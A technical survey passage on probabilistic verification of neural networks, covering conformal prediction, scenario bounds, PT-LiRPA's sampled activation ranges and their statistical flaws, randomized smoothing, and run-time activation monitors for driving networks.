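The same problem arises when a guarantee has to hold over many time steps. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) bounds the errors of a neural network that estimates a vehicle's state from images or laser scans. According to the paper, a union bound over time steps becomes too loose to be useful as the time horizon grows. Methods that treat a whole trajectory as one sample can give tighter bounds.

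For a layer, we can likewise treat the whole activation vector as one sample. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe a method that gives each vector a single score. A separate data set first provides a centre $c_k$ and a scale $\tau_k$ for each neuron $k$. The score of a new input $x$ is its largest scaled distance from the centre,

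$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{|z_k(x) - c_k|}{\tau_k}.$$

The box contains every vector with $|z_k - c_k| \le q\,\tau_k$ for all $k$, where $q$ is the largest score in a fresh sample. A new input leaves this box exactly when its score exceeds $q$. Covering both ends of all 1,000 ranges therefore requires only an upper bound on the score, for which 59 samples are enough.

We must fix the centres and scales before drawing the 59 samples, using separate data. Poor scales make the box too wide but don't affect its guarantee. A single neuron with unusually extreme values can also widen every range, because all the ranges share the factor $q$. If the neurons behave similarly, the box needn't be wider than separate ranges. For 1,000 neurons with independent, normally distributed activations and known scales, the joint box typically extends about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, compared with about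 4.5 for separate maxima from 198,000 samples.

Hashemi and colleagues used such scores on networks that label every pixel of an image, including one with 8.3 million outputs. With 8,000 samples and the second-highest score as the threshold, they obtained 99.9% coverage at 99.7% confidence for all the outputs together. A plain box is very loose in so many dimensions, so they first built a convex hull from other sampled outputs and used the score only for the distance between new outputs and the hull.

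They also checked the plain box on a small example, a network with two outputs and 784 inputs, each drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. They used the third-highest of 200,000 scores as the threshold and aimed to miss at most 100 inputs per million. Of a million new random inputs, 13 fell outside the box, compared with a theoretical average of 15.

### Conformal prediction, scenario optimisation and held-out tests

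Choosing a threshold from the scores of a fresh sample is called split conformal prediction. Its usual guarantee is about coverage averaged over samples. For example, using the largest of 19 scores as the threshold gives an average coverage of 19/20, or 95%. But the probability that a single sample gives at least 95% coverage is only $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 62%.

Someone who verifies a network once, with one sample, usually needs the guarantee to hold for that sample. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects conformal prediction to Wilks's method, which gives the distribution of coverage. If the threshold leaves out the top $j$ of the $n+1$ gaps, coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters $n+1-j$ and $j$. With 1,000 scores, we can leave out the 49 highest and still have 95% coverage on average. To be 95% confident that coverage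 is at least 95%, we can leave out only the 38 highest.

The two guarantees also rest on different assumptions. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the average guarantee needs only exchangeable scores, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Its guarantee for a given sample assumes that the scores are independent and come from one distribution.

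Scenario optimisation instead chooses the smallest region of a given type that contains all the samples. If the problem is convex and the region has $d$ adjustable numbers, then

$$\Pr(\text{coverage} < R) \;\le\; \sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n}{i}(1-R)^i R^{\,n-i}.$$

This is Wilks's formula for one end when $d=1$ and for both ends when $d=2$. A box with one adjustable end for each of 1,000 neurons has $d=1{,}000$, so the bound requires about 21,000 samples, far fewer than the union bound. With both ends adjustable, it requires about 41,000. It needs fewer samples than the union bound because at most $d$ samples determine where the sides of the box lie.

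A held-out test is simpler still. We fix the region by any method, then draw fresh samples and count how many fall outside it. If none of 59 do, we can claim 95% coverage at 95% confidence. If we allow one to fall outside, we need 93 samples for the same claim. In either case, we have to choose the sample size in advance. The guarantee doesn't depend on how we made the region, so the test works for boxes, ellipsoids and regions with hand-picked margins.

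| Method for 1,000 neurons | What we fix before sampling | Samples for 95% coverage at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate maxima with a union bound | Nothing | About 198,000 |
| Smallest box, one end per neuron | Type of region | About 21,000 |
| Joint score | Centre and scale of each neuron | 59 |
| Held-out test | The whole region | 59 if none fall outside |

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, compared these methods on a simulated oscillator. They fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated end states and set the failure probability to one in a billion. With 1,500 fresh samples, the held-out test gave an average upper bound of 2.26% on the share of end states outside the ellipse. A conformal bound based on the same number of misses was 2.80%. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%.

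The conformal limit is higher because that method requires us to choose the error rate before seeing the data. Setting the rate from the observed number of misses is valid only if the bound also allows for every other number of misses we might have observed. Dietrich and colleagues point out that earlier work skipped this correction. They recommend the held-out test for a region already fixed, and scenario optimisation for fitting a region and bounding its error with the same data. Conformal prediction is useful for adjusting a region that fits poorly.

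### What a false proof looks like

All of these guarantees allow some inputs to fall outside the region, and the network may fail on them. Let $h$ be a hidden activation that is uniform on $[0,1]$, and let the tail compute

$$f = 0.05 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h - 0.9).$$

The output is negative when $h$ exceeds 0.95, so the requirement $f > 0$ fails on 5% of inputs. Suppose the perturbation set is the range of $h$ over 59 samples. If any sample exceeds 0.95, the verifier finds a counterexample. With probability $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.85%, none does, and the verifier proves that $f$ is positive over the whole range. The proof is valid for that range, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that $f$ is positive on all inputs.

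Even at 95% confidence, more than 5% of such proofs can be false. If the requirement failed only for $h$ above 0.999, there would be a 94% chance that all 59 samples missed the failures. We would need 2,995 samples to reduce this to 5%. In general, if a fraction $p$ of inputs fail and they all lie at one end of the range, the probability of a false proof from $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$, which approaches 1 as the failures become rarer.

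Rarer failures also do less harm when inputs arrive at random. The probability that we get a false proof and the next random input then fails is $p(1-p)^n$. With 59 samples, this is at most about 0.6% for any $p$. The sampled range therefore gives useful protection against random failures but can't rule them out.

The confidence also assumes that we don't redraw the sample until the proof succeeds. In the original example, someone who tries 20 separate samples of 59 has about a 63% chance of at least one false proof. Publishing only the successful attempt would hide this. One way to avoid the problem is to use old samples to find a region that verifies, then test the final region on fresh ones.

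### Coverage and the worst case

An adversary can choose inputs that random sampling almost never produces. Consider a neuron that sums 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a handwritten-digit image, each drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. The sum has a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of about 8.1. In 350,000 samples, the number Marzari and colleagues use on digit networks of this input size, the largest sum is about 429 on average, while the true maximum is 784.

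By Wilks's formula, a range with this upper end covers more than 99.999% of random inputs at 95% confidence. But the upper end is less than a tenth of the way from the mean to the maximum. More samples would hardly help, because the probability that a random input reaches 588, halfway from the mean to the maximum, is below $10^{-139}$. An adversary can leave the range without an extreme input. Raising each pixel of a typical image by 0.06, up to the limit of 1, increases the sum to about 438, which is above the range.

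Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of gap in a more realistic setting in *Targeted search shows that random-device testing underestimates worst-case error*. They simulated neural networks that run partly on optical hardware, whose 32 settings can each vary within a manufacturing tolerance. For each of 120 trained models, they compared 1,000 random devices with one found by searching for large errors. For every model, the error of the device found by search was 1.06 to 2.71 times that of the worst random device.

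The search used more evaluations than the 1,000 random tests, but it still found larger errors when Roy and colleagues gave both methods the same number. Across 24 models, the error it found was 1.21 to 2.26 times as large as the error from random sampling. For one model on each of four tasks, they also tried 100,000 random devices, and the worst reached only 47% to 68% of the error the search had found.

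They also fitted curves to the largest random errors to estimate the maximum possible error. On two of the four tasks, this estimate was smaller than an error the search had already found, which is direct evidence against relying on tail extrapolation to find the worst case. The search itself gives only a lower bound on the worst error. The experiments simulated the hardware and used representative tolerances, so the exact ratios may not apply to real devices.

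### How many samples the worst case needs

Geometric accuracy requires a sample size that depends on the number of inputs, while coverage does not. Liu and colleagues, whose robot-arm experiments we described earlier, distinguish these two goals for systems that evolve over time. A coverage guarantee limits the total probability of the states that an estimate misses. Geometric accuracy, which they want instead, requires every reachable state to lie within a distance $r$ of the estimated set, and every point of that set to lie within $r$ of a reachable state.

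Coverage implies this kind of accuracy only if every neighbourhood of the reachable set has enough probability. A thin spike may contain almost no probability but extend far from the rest of the set. Liu and colleagues exclude such spikes from the initial set and assume a limit on how much the system can stretch distances. Their result on exponential growth, mentioned earlier, has an exact form: even under these assumptions, any method using $N$ independent samples can fail with a probability above $\delta$ if

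$$N < \frac12\left(\frac{\rho}{2r}\right)^{d}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $\rho$ is the largest stretch the assumptions allow times the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. For $r = \rho/10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 450,000 samples in 8 dimensions and about $10^{14}$ in 20. It applies to the hardest system that meets the assumptions, so a particular system may need far fewer. It doesn't apply to methods that choose each new sample based on earlier ones, such as the guided search in the robot-arm experiments.

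A neural network's head differs in that it can map many inputs to a few neurons or a few inputs to many. But even for the range of one neuron, the available guarantees become very weak in high dimensions. Marzari and colleagues use the neuron's Lipschitz constant to bound how far a sampled minimum is from the true one, and note that the bound may be too loose to be useful when there are many inputs. For the sum of 784 inputs, the constant is 28. With 350,000 samples, the guaranteed probability of coming within 28 of the true extreme is less than $10^{-647}$.

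### When the inputs change

The coverage guarantee applies to the distribution that produced the samples. If we sample uniformly from a set of allowed perturbations, the guarantee gives little assurance about the perturbations an attacker would choose. Hashemi and colleagues assume uniform sampling and leave worst-case distributions to future work.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if the distribution shifts by a total variation distance of at most $\rho$, coverage falls by at most $\rho$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and "the input falls inside the region" is one such event. A region with 95% coverage therefore keeps at least 92% after a shift of 0.03. The bound holds for both the average guarantee and the guarantee for a given sample.

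However, a change that looks small can produce a large total variation distance. Suppose every input in the 784-input example rises by 0.06, again capped at 1. For one input, the old and new distributions share 94% of their probability. For all 784 together, they share $0.94^{784}$, or about $10^{-21}$, so the distance is almost exactly 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Most of the shifted inputs do leave the sampled range.

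Another measure, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for how far the inputs move. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses it to derive lower limits on the coverage of image classifiers after a shift. We can use a similar idea for activation ranges if we know how fast the head can change. When no input moves by more than 0.06, the sum of 784 inputs changes by at most about 47, so extending the sampled range by that amount at each end preserves its coverage after any such shift.

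Changing the network can also invalidate the guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how updating the safety margins of a group of controlled agents changes how the agents behave, and so changes the distribution of the errors that the margins were meant to cover. Similarly, fine-tuning the head of a network changes its activations, so we need a new sample even if the inputs stay the same.

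Coverage can fail for some kinds of input even when the overall distribution hasn't changed. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that average coverage doesn't imply coverage for each subgroup. If night-time images make up 5% of a driving data set, a region can have 95% coverage overall while excluding all of them. If the system operates only at night, the region's coverage is zero. Where we can identify such groups in advance, we can sample each separately, but every group then needs its own 59 samples for the same guarantee.

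## What happens when sampled ranges are used inside bound propagation?

A verifier can also use sampled ranges as intermediate bounds. The perturbation is then still applied to the input, and the verifier's result is a claim about every input in $C$. A sampled range that is too narrow can make that claim false, as in the opening example with the requirement $a_2 < 0.4$. In PT-LiRPA ("probabilistically tightened linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis"), Marzari and colleagues accept this risk to get tighter bounds and try to limit its probability.

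### How PT-LiRPA works

PT-LiRPA changes only how backward linear propagation gets its intermediate bounds:

1. Draw $n$ inputs uniformly from $C$ and run the network on all of them.
2. For each hidden neuron, take the smallest and largest pre-activations, $\tilde l$ and $\tilde u$, as the ends of its range. Optionally, widen the range at both ends.
3. Use these ranges to choose the lines around each ReLU.
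4. Run the backward recursion as usual and minimise the resulting linear function over all of $C$.

Step 3 uses the lines described earlier, with $\tilde l$ and $\tilde u$ in place of $l$ and $u$. The verifier treats a neuron as always active if its whole sampled range is positive, and as always inactive if the whole range is negative. For a perturbation set $S$ at a hidden layer, the same steps work with activation vectors drawn from $S$.

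Marzari and colleagues illustrate this on the toy network mentioned earlier, whose interval bounds are $-56$ to $32$. Its inputs satisfy $-2 \le x_1 \le 2$ and $-1 \le x_2 \le 3$, and it computes

$$z_1 = 2x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = -3x_1 + 4x_2, \quad z_3 = 4a_1 - 2a_2, \quad z_4 = 2a_1 + a_2,$$

$$f = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_3) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_4), \qquad a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_i).$$

The output runs from $-33$ to about $18.9$. CROWN, with interval arithmetic for the intermediate bounds, gives $-42$ to $24.3$. PT-LiRPA, with 10,000 samples and widened ranges, gives about $-34.9$ to $24.3$.

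Nearly all of the improvement comes from the range of $z_3$. Interval arithmetic puts its upper end at 28 by combining $a_1 = 7$ with $a_2 = 0$, but no input produces both values. The true maximum is 22, at the input $(2, 1.5)$. The largest sampled value was 21.9, and widening raised it to 22.28. This smaller upper end lowers the line above the ReLU. The output subtracts twice the ReLU, so the output's lower bound rises.

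Sound methods can achieve much of this too. With exact intermediate ranges, the same calculation gives $-34.55$. If the verifier tunes the slope of the lower line around $a_2$ when it bounds $z_3$, it gets a valid upper end of 24.5 for $z_3$ and an output bound of about $-37.8$.

### A guarantee for most of the region

Suppose every hidden neuron's value at an input $x$ lies inside its sampled range. Each line is then on the correct side of its ReLU at those values, so every step of the recursion is valid for $x$, and $f(x) \ge \Lambda x + d$. This holds even if other inputs produce hidden values outside the ranges.

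If $x$ leaves a range, the bound can fail, because the "upper" line lies below the ReLU outside $[\tilde l, \tilde u]$. A neuron with only negative samples is a more serious problem, because the verifier treats its output as zero everywhere. For example, suppose a neuron subtracts 440 from the sum of 784 inputs discussed in the previous section. Its value can reach 344, but it will almost certainly never be positive in 350,000 samples, so the verifier ignores the neuron unless its range is widened.

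The weaker of PT-LiRPA's two theorems says that, with confidence $\psi$, the linear bound holds on at least a fraction $R$ of $C$. In a network with $m$ neurons, each range may miss a fraction $(1-R)/m$ of the inputs, and the number of samples per neuron must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\psi^{1/m})}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-R)/m\big)}.$$

As noted in the previous section, this formula is valid for only one end of a range. In the toy network, with $R = 0.999$ and $\psi = 0.99$, it requires about 24,000 samples per neuron, while the correct formula for both ends requires about 33,000. Marzari and colleagues describe their 10,000 samples as sufficient, but their own formula gives a confidence of only about 71% with that many.

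The proof also multiplies the neurons' confidences together, which is valid if each neuron has its own sample, but the algorithm reuses one sample for all of them. A union bound fixes this and lowers the confidence only slightly, from 99% to 98.995%.

More samples would fix these problems, but the theorem would still guarantee only that $f$ is positive on at least a fraction $R$ of $C$ when the verifier reports that $f$ is positive. Random testing can support the same conclusion. If $f$ is positive on 4,603 random inputs, we can claim with 99% confidence that it is positive on at least 99.9% of $C$, however many neurons the network has. Covering activation vectors that no input produces doesn't help either, because the perturbation is on the input. The weaker theorem therefore has no advantage over direct testing for proving robustness.

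### Widening the ranges to cover every input

The stronger theorem is meant to hold for every input in $C$, and it requires an estimate of how far each sampled range falls short of the true range.

The Lipschitz bound mentioned in the previous section is one such estimate, but its formula contains two mistakes. It uses the volume of a ball around the input that minimises the neuron's value, without excluding any part of the ball outside $C$ or dividing by the volume of $C$. For the neuron $4a - 2b$ from the earlier example and 100 samples, the formula gives a lower bound of 98% on the chance that the sampled minimum is within 0.5 of the true one, but the actual chance is 32%. With both corrections, the formula gives a lower bound of 22%, which is true but not very useful.

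Marzari and colleagues then turn to extreme value theory. Let $Y_1 \le Y_2 \le \dots$ be a neuron's sampled values in increasing order. PT-LiRPA lowers the bottom of the range by

$$\frac{Y_2 - Y_1}{(1-p)^{-a} - 1},$$

where $p$ is the allowed probability of failure at that end and $a$ describes how the samples thin out near the minimum. It treats the top end in the same way. By the theorem, a neuron's range then contains all of its values on $C$ with probability at least $1-2p$. A union bound gives $1-2mp$ for all $m$ neurons.

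The idea behind this formula is sound. When the probability of sampling a value within $y$ of the true minimum is close to $cy^a$ for small $y$, *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* gives conditions under which sample minima follow the corresponding limit law, $1-\exp(-cy^a)$. Laurens de Haan had already studied the case of uniform samples and a single minimum point in 1981. In *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics*, De Carvalho encourages people who use random search to compute such intervals.

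We can check the exponent directly. Replace each sampled value with the probability of drawing a smaller one, and call the two smallest results $U_1$ and $U_2$. Given $U_2$, the value $U_1$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $U_2$, so the ratio $V = U_1/U_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1. Let $D$ be the distance from $Y_1$ down to the true minimum, and let $G = Y_2 - Y_1$. These probabilities are proportional to the $a$th power of the distance from the minimum, so

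$$V = \left(\frac{D}{D+G}\right)^{a}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D = \frac{G}{V^{-1/a}-1}.$$

With probability $1-p$, the ratio $V$ is at most $1-p$, and then $D$ is at most $G/\big((1-p)^{-1/a}-1\big)$. The exponent should therefore be $-1/a$, but the lemma and the algorithm in the journal version both have $-a$. The paper states the limit law with the same $a$ and estimates $a$ to match, so a different definition of $a$ doesn't explain the discrepancy.

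The two formulas agree only when $a = 1$. For small $p$, the correct margin is about $a^2$ times the printed one. If we use the printed margin, the confidence at one end is $(1-p)^{a^2}$ instead of $1-p$. With $p = 0.01$, the confidence is 96% for $a = 2$ and 37% for $a = 10$. A neuron that depends linearly on $d$ inputs over a box has its extremes at corners, which gives $a = d$, so the confidence can be far below $1-p$ when there are many inputs.

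Correcting the exponent isn't enough, because $a$ itself is hard to estimate. PT-LiRPA uses

$$a \approx \frac{\log\nu}{\log\dfrac{Y_\nu - Y_3}{Y_3 - Y_2}}, \qquad \nu = \lfloor n^{0.85}\rfloor.$$

For 350,000 samples, $\nu$ is about 52,000, so $Y_\nu$ is larger than nearly 15% of the sample and carries little information about the extreme tail. For the sum of 784 inputs, the true $a$ is 784, but the estimate is typically about 3. With this estimate and $p = 0.01$, the printed formula raises the upper end from about 429 to about 484, still far below the true maximum of 784. Correcting the exponent raises the upper end above 900, so interval arithmetic would give a tighter range.

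The toy network also has errors of this kind. After widening, the upper end for $z_1$ is 6.99, but the input $(2,3)$ gives 7. The upper end for $z_4$ is 19.92, but the same input gives 20. The final output bounds are still valid because the straight lines leave enough slack to cover these errors.

If the widened ranges were reliable, we could apply the formula directly to the output and avoid the union bound over hidden neurons. Marzari and colleagues tried this on the toy network and got an upper end of 18.83, slightly below the true maximum. They argue that linear propagation protects against such errors because it overestimates the output range. It often will, but the theorem doesn't establish how large the overestimate is or whether it is enough.

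### How much confidence remains

For a total confidence of 99% over 1,000 neurons, we need $2 \cdot 1000 \cdot p \le 0.01$, so $p$ can be at most 0.000005. The margin is roughly proportional to $1/p$, so it is about 2,000 times as large as with $p = 0.01$.

The table shows the effect for the neuron $4a-2b$ with 350,000 samples, assuming we know $a = 2$. The true range is 12 wide, and the sampled maximum is only 0.012 too low on average.

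| Allowed failure probability $p$ at one end | Average margin with exponent $-a$ | Average margin with exponent $-1/a$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| 0.000005 | 599 | 2,397 |

Marzari and colleagues report that, for six handwritten-digit networks with $p = 0.01$ and 350,000 samples, the average margin was 8.3% of the smallest observed value. This figure, which they call an estimation error, measures only the size of the margin and can't show whether it was large enough. They also chose the exponent 0.85 in $\nu$ partly because it kept this figure low. With $p = 0.01$ and 1,000 neurons, the union bound gives no guarantee. With $p = 0.000005$, the average margin would be more than 160 times the smallest observed value.

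Another PT-LiRPA experiment points to the same problem. It varied $1-p$ on a digit network with 1,024 neurons per layer and compared the output bounds with those of α-CROWN. PT-LiRPA's bounds were tighter up to 99.5% but looser above that. The union bound requires $1-p$ to be more than 99.999%, so it is hard to see how the experiments below could have the stated total confidence of 99% and still improve so much on sound bounds.

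Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of $1-2mp$ for the whole run, which also doesn't account for branch and bound. Whenever the algorithm splits $C$, it draws new samples and re-estimates every range for each part. Each part has its own chance of error, so for $K$ parts the union bound gives a confidence of $1-2mpK$. If the chance of error is 1% for each part, this falls to zero at 100 parts. Reusing the ranges estimated for $C$ would avoid the problem, since a range valid on $C$ is valid on every part of it, but the ranges would no longer get tighter as the parts get smaller.

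Searching for the largest radius that verifies reduces confidence in a similar way. For one network, Marzari and colleagues estimated the ranges 253 times to find the radii of ten images, or about 25 times per image. If each estimate has a 1% chance of error, a union bound gives about 75% confidence in each radius. Errors also tend to make the radius too large, because the search moves on to larger radii after a false proof.

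### Certified radii and competition benchmarks

Marzari and colleagues compared the average radii that four methods certify on seven image classifiers, using ten images for each classifier. CROWN is sound, while PROVEN and randomized smoothing are earlier probabilistic methods, described below. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR contains small colour photographs.

| Network (layers × neurons) | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
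|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| MNIST 3 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| MNIST 2 × 1,024, tanh | 0.0183 | 0.0292 | 0.0230 | 0.0295 |
| MNIST 3 × 1,024, tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0136 | 0.0129 | 0.0257 |
| MNIST 4 × 1,024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| CIFAR 5 × 2,048, ReLU | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR 7 × 1,024, ReLU | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

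PT-LiRPA's radii were 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's. On the deepest network, they were about 25% smaller than randomized smoothing's. Radii varied widely between images. On the first network, for example, PT-LiRPA's had a mean of 0.0558 and a standard deviation of 0.0207. The PROVEN figures come from its original paper, so they may be for different images. On three of the digit networks, PT-LiRPA's radii were 1.4 to 1.9 times those of α-CROWN and two newer sound methods.

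Some of the gain probably comes from ranges that are too narrow. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic already gives exact ranges over a box, so sampling can only make them worse. For a neuron with 784 inputs and normally distributed weights, 350,000 samples typically span only about 12% of the true range. Adding the margin printed in the paper, with $p = 0.01$, increases the coverage to about 30%. If a network has only one hidden layer, any improvement over CROWN's intermediate bounds must come from ranges that are too narrow. This would apply to the networks labelled 2 × 1,024 if the label counts the output layer, as the paper's notation does elsewhere.

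There is also some evidence that the final bounds are often valid. For one image and one digit network, Marzari and colleagues computed the exact ranges of all ten outputs. PT-LiRPA's ranges, with $p = 0.01$, contained the exact ranges and were tighter than α-CROWN's. However, one image is too few to estimate how often the bounds fail.

The method is fast, though perhaps not quite as fast as reported. Marzari and colleagues report sampling 350,000 inputs on the first network in about one millisecond. This would require more than 500 trillion operations per second, over ten times the rated speed of their graphics card for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The timer probably stopped before the card had finished. The total time is a better measure, and it rose from 35.7 to 47.4 seconds, partly because the search continued to larger radii.

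They also added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and tested it on four benchmarks from the 2022 and 2023 verification competitions. On two benchmarks with small networks, α,β-CROWN decided every property both with and without PT-LiRPA. With PT-LiRPA, the total time fell from 26 to 16 seconds on one and rose from 90 to 92 seconds on the other.

The difference was bigger on the larger image networks. One benchmark varies the lighting of an image through 16 parameters and uses a network with about 45,000 neurons. The sound verifier took 1,554 seconds and left 2 of the 72 properties undecided, while PT-LiRPA decided all 72 in 409 seconds. On a residual network with 19 layers, the sound verifier took 1,430 seconds and left 6 of 24 properties undecided, while PT-LiRPA decided all 24 in 426 seconds.

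PT-LiRPA classified all eight previously undecided properties as safe, but the paper has no sound result to compare these answers with. For the properties that both versions decided, the numbers of safe and unsafe results match. This is only weak evidence of reliability, because a false proof is possible only when the property is false, and the verifier's initial attack finds many of the false properties before the sampled ranges are used. A better test would use networks with planted failures that attacks rarely find.

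### Other probabilistic guarantees

Marzari and colleagues list PROVEN, randomized smoothing and PT-LiRPA all with at least 99% confidence, but the probability means something different for each method.

PROVEN combines a sound linear bound with a concentration inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent random terms strays far from its mean. Suppose CROWN has proved $f(x) \ge \Lambda x + d$ on $C$, and each coordinate of the input varies independently and uniformly within $\varepsilon$ of $x_0$. Let $\tau = \Lambda x_0 + d$ be the bound at the centre. If $\tau$ is positive, Hoeffding's inequality gives

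$$\Pr\big(f(x) \le 0\big) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\tau^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|\Lambda\|_2^2}\right).$$

To keep this probability below 1%, $\tau$ must be at least $3.03\,\varepsilon\|\Lambda\|_2$. A worst-case proof requires $\tau > \varepsilon\|\Lambda\|_1$, which is up to 28 times $\varepsilon\|\Lambda\|_2$ for 784 inputs, so a probabilistic radius can be larger. The result applies to the original network and doesn't depend on a sample. However, it covers only 99% of random perturbations, so an adversary can still choose one from the remaining 1%.

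Randomized smoothing does protect against an adversary, but it changes the classifier. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. Suppose this class has probability $q > 1/2$ under the noise. Moving the input by a Euclidean distance $r$ can reduce that probability to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class therefore stays the most likely one as long as

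$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $q = 0.9$, this radius is 0.32. In practice, we estimate a lower limit for $q$ from noisy samples, and the confidence is the probability that this limit is correct. If the limit is correct, the guarantee covers every input within the radius. The guarantee does not apply to the original network without noise.

The choice of distance also affects the comparison. A Euclidean ball of radius 0.32 around a 784-pixel image contains all changes of up to $0.32/28$, about 0.011, per pixel. PT-LiRPA's radii limit the change to each pixel, and Marzari and colleagues don't describe any conversion of the smoothing radii. If those radii are Euclidean, the table makes randomized smoothing look much stronger than it was.

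Hashemi and colleagues' method for image segmentation uses a surrogate, a simpler model whose outputs are easy to enclose. An earlier version trained a small ReLU network as the surrogate and verified it exactly, but the verification ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change. The newer version needs no training and uses the convex hull of sampled outputs described in the previous section. Its surrogate runs the original network and then moves each output to the nearest point in the hull, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, so its outputs always lie in the hull. The method then uses conformal prediction on fresh images to compute a box that bounds the difference between the network and the surrogate, and enlarges the hull by that box.

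For networks with millions of outputs, Hashemi and colleagues first compress the outputs to a few principal directions and include the compression error in the box. A poor surrogate makes the enclosure larger but doesn't invalidate it, because the box accounts for the difference between the surrogate and the original network. The guarantee therefore applies to the original network, but only for perturbations drawn from the same distribution as the samples. The slowest network in the main experiments took about 18 minutes on average.

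*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses samples only to decide how to split the input space, so they can't make the result false. The method assumes Gaussian inputs and calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that the output is safe. It starts with a box that contains almost all of the distribution. It then repeatedly takes the most probable undecided box and samples points in it, favouring those whose outputs lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A regression tree fitted to these points splits the box into smaller ones, and CROWN tries to prove each of them entirely safe or entirely unsafe.

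The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. Both bounds are guaranteed if the input distribution is correct, because the samples only determine where to split the boxes. Poor samples leave more probability in boxes that are not proved safe or unsafe.

Li and colleagues tested the method on nine networks from the aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs. For one network, they showed in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output is at least 98.47%. Across all nine, the gap between the upper and lower limits on this probability was 0.015 to 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for an earlier tool, ProbStar. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, the gap ranged from about 0.08 to 0.65. A gap of 0.65 is too wide to be of much use, and image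 networks have far more inputs than these controllers.

| Method | What it covers | Model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-LiRPA, weaker theorem | A fraction $R$ of the region | Original network | An unlucky sample, or an input in the uncovered part |
| PT-LiRPA, stronger theorem | Every input in the region, if the margins are large enough | Original network | Margins that are too small |
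| PROVEN | Most random perturbations | Original network | A rare or deliberately chosen perturbation |
| Randomized smoothing | Every input within the radius | Smoothed classifier | An unlucky set of noise samples |
| Conformal surrogate | Most random perturbations | Original network | An unlucky sample, or a rare or deliberately chosen perturbation |
| Probabilistic hulls | The probability of a safe output, between two limits | Original network | A wrong input distribution |

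## Can monitoring or clamping activations restore a firm guarantee?

A sampled range may miss some activations that real inputs produce. We usually can't rule this out in advance, but we can check whether each new input's activations fall within the range. We can also modify the network so that its activations never leave the range.

### Checking each input as it arrives

Assume-guarantee verification proves a property under an assumption and uses a run-time monitor to check that assumption. Cheng and colleagues developed a version for the driving network described earlier. They run the head on the training images and fit an envelope $S$ around the activation vectors in a late layer. A verifier then proves that the tail is safe everywhere in $S$. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm whenever an activation vector lies outside $S$.

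For every input that raises no alarm, the proved property holds:

$$h(x) \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) = t(h(x)) > 0.$$

This is the containment argument applied to one input at a time, so every input that violates the property raises an alarm. The argument makes no assumption about where $x$ came from, so it holds for any distribution of inputs and even for inputs chosen by an adversary.

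The small network's false requirement $a_2 < 0.4$ held on the sampled range $[0, 0.3]$. A monitor raises an alarm on the input $(0.6, 0.1)$, which the proof didn't cover. If inputs are uniform on $C$, 1 in 18 raises an alarm, and a quarter of those violate the requirement.

The guarantee no longer depends on the quality of the sample, which now affects how often the alarm goes off. With a range that has 95% coverage, at most 5% of inputs from the same distribution raise an alarm. If the distribution changes, the alarm rate may rise sharply, but the guarantee still holds for inputs that raise no alarm.

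The monitor has to check everything the proof assumes, including any skip connections that bypass the layer. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a monitor that tolerates a few neurons outside their ranges, which reduces false alarms. A proof over the box doesn't cover the extra vectors such a monitor accepts.

For many requirements, it would be simpler to check the output directly. We could raise an alarm whenever a network steers far to the left, instead of proving that it never does and then monitoring a hidden layer. This gives the same guarantee with no false alarms. But with a proof, designers know before deployment that the network can't violate the requirement inside the envelope. A hidden-layer alarm can also reveal an unfamiliar input when the output looks harmless. Cheng and colleagues recommend monitoring late layers even without verification, because an unusual value may mean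 that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

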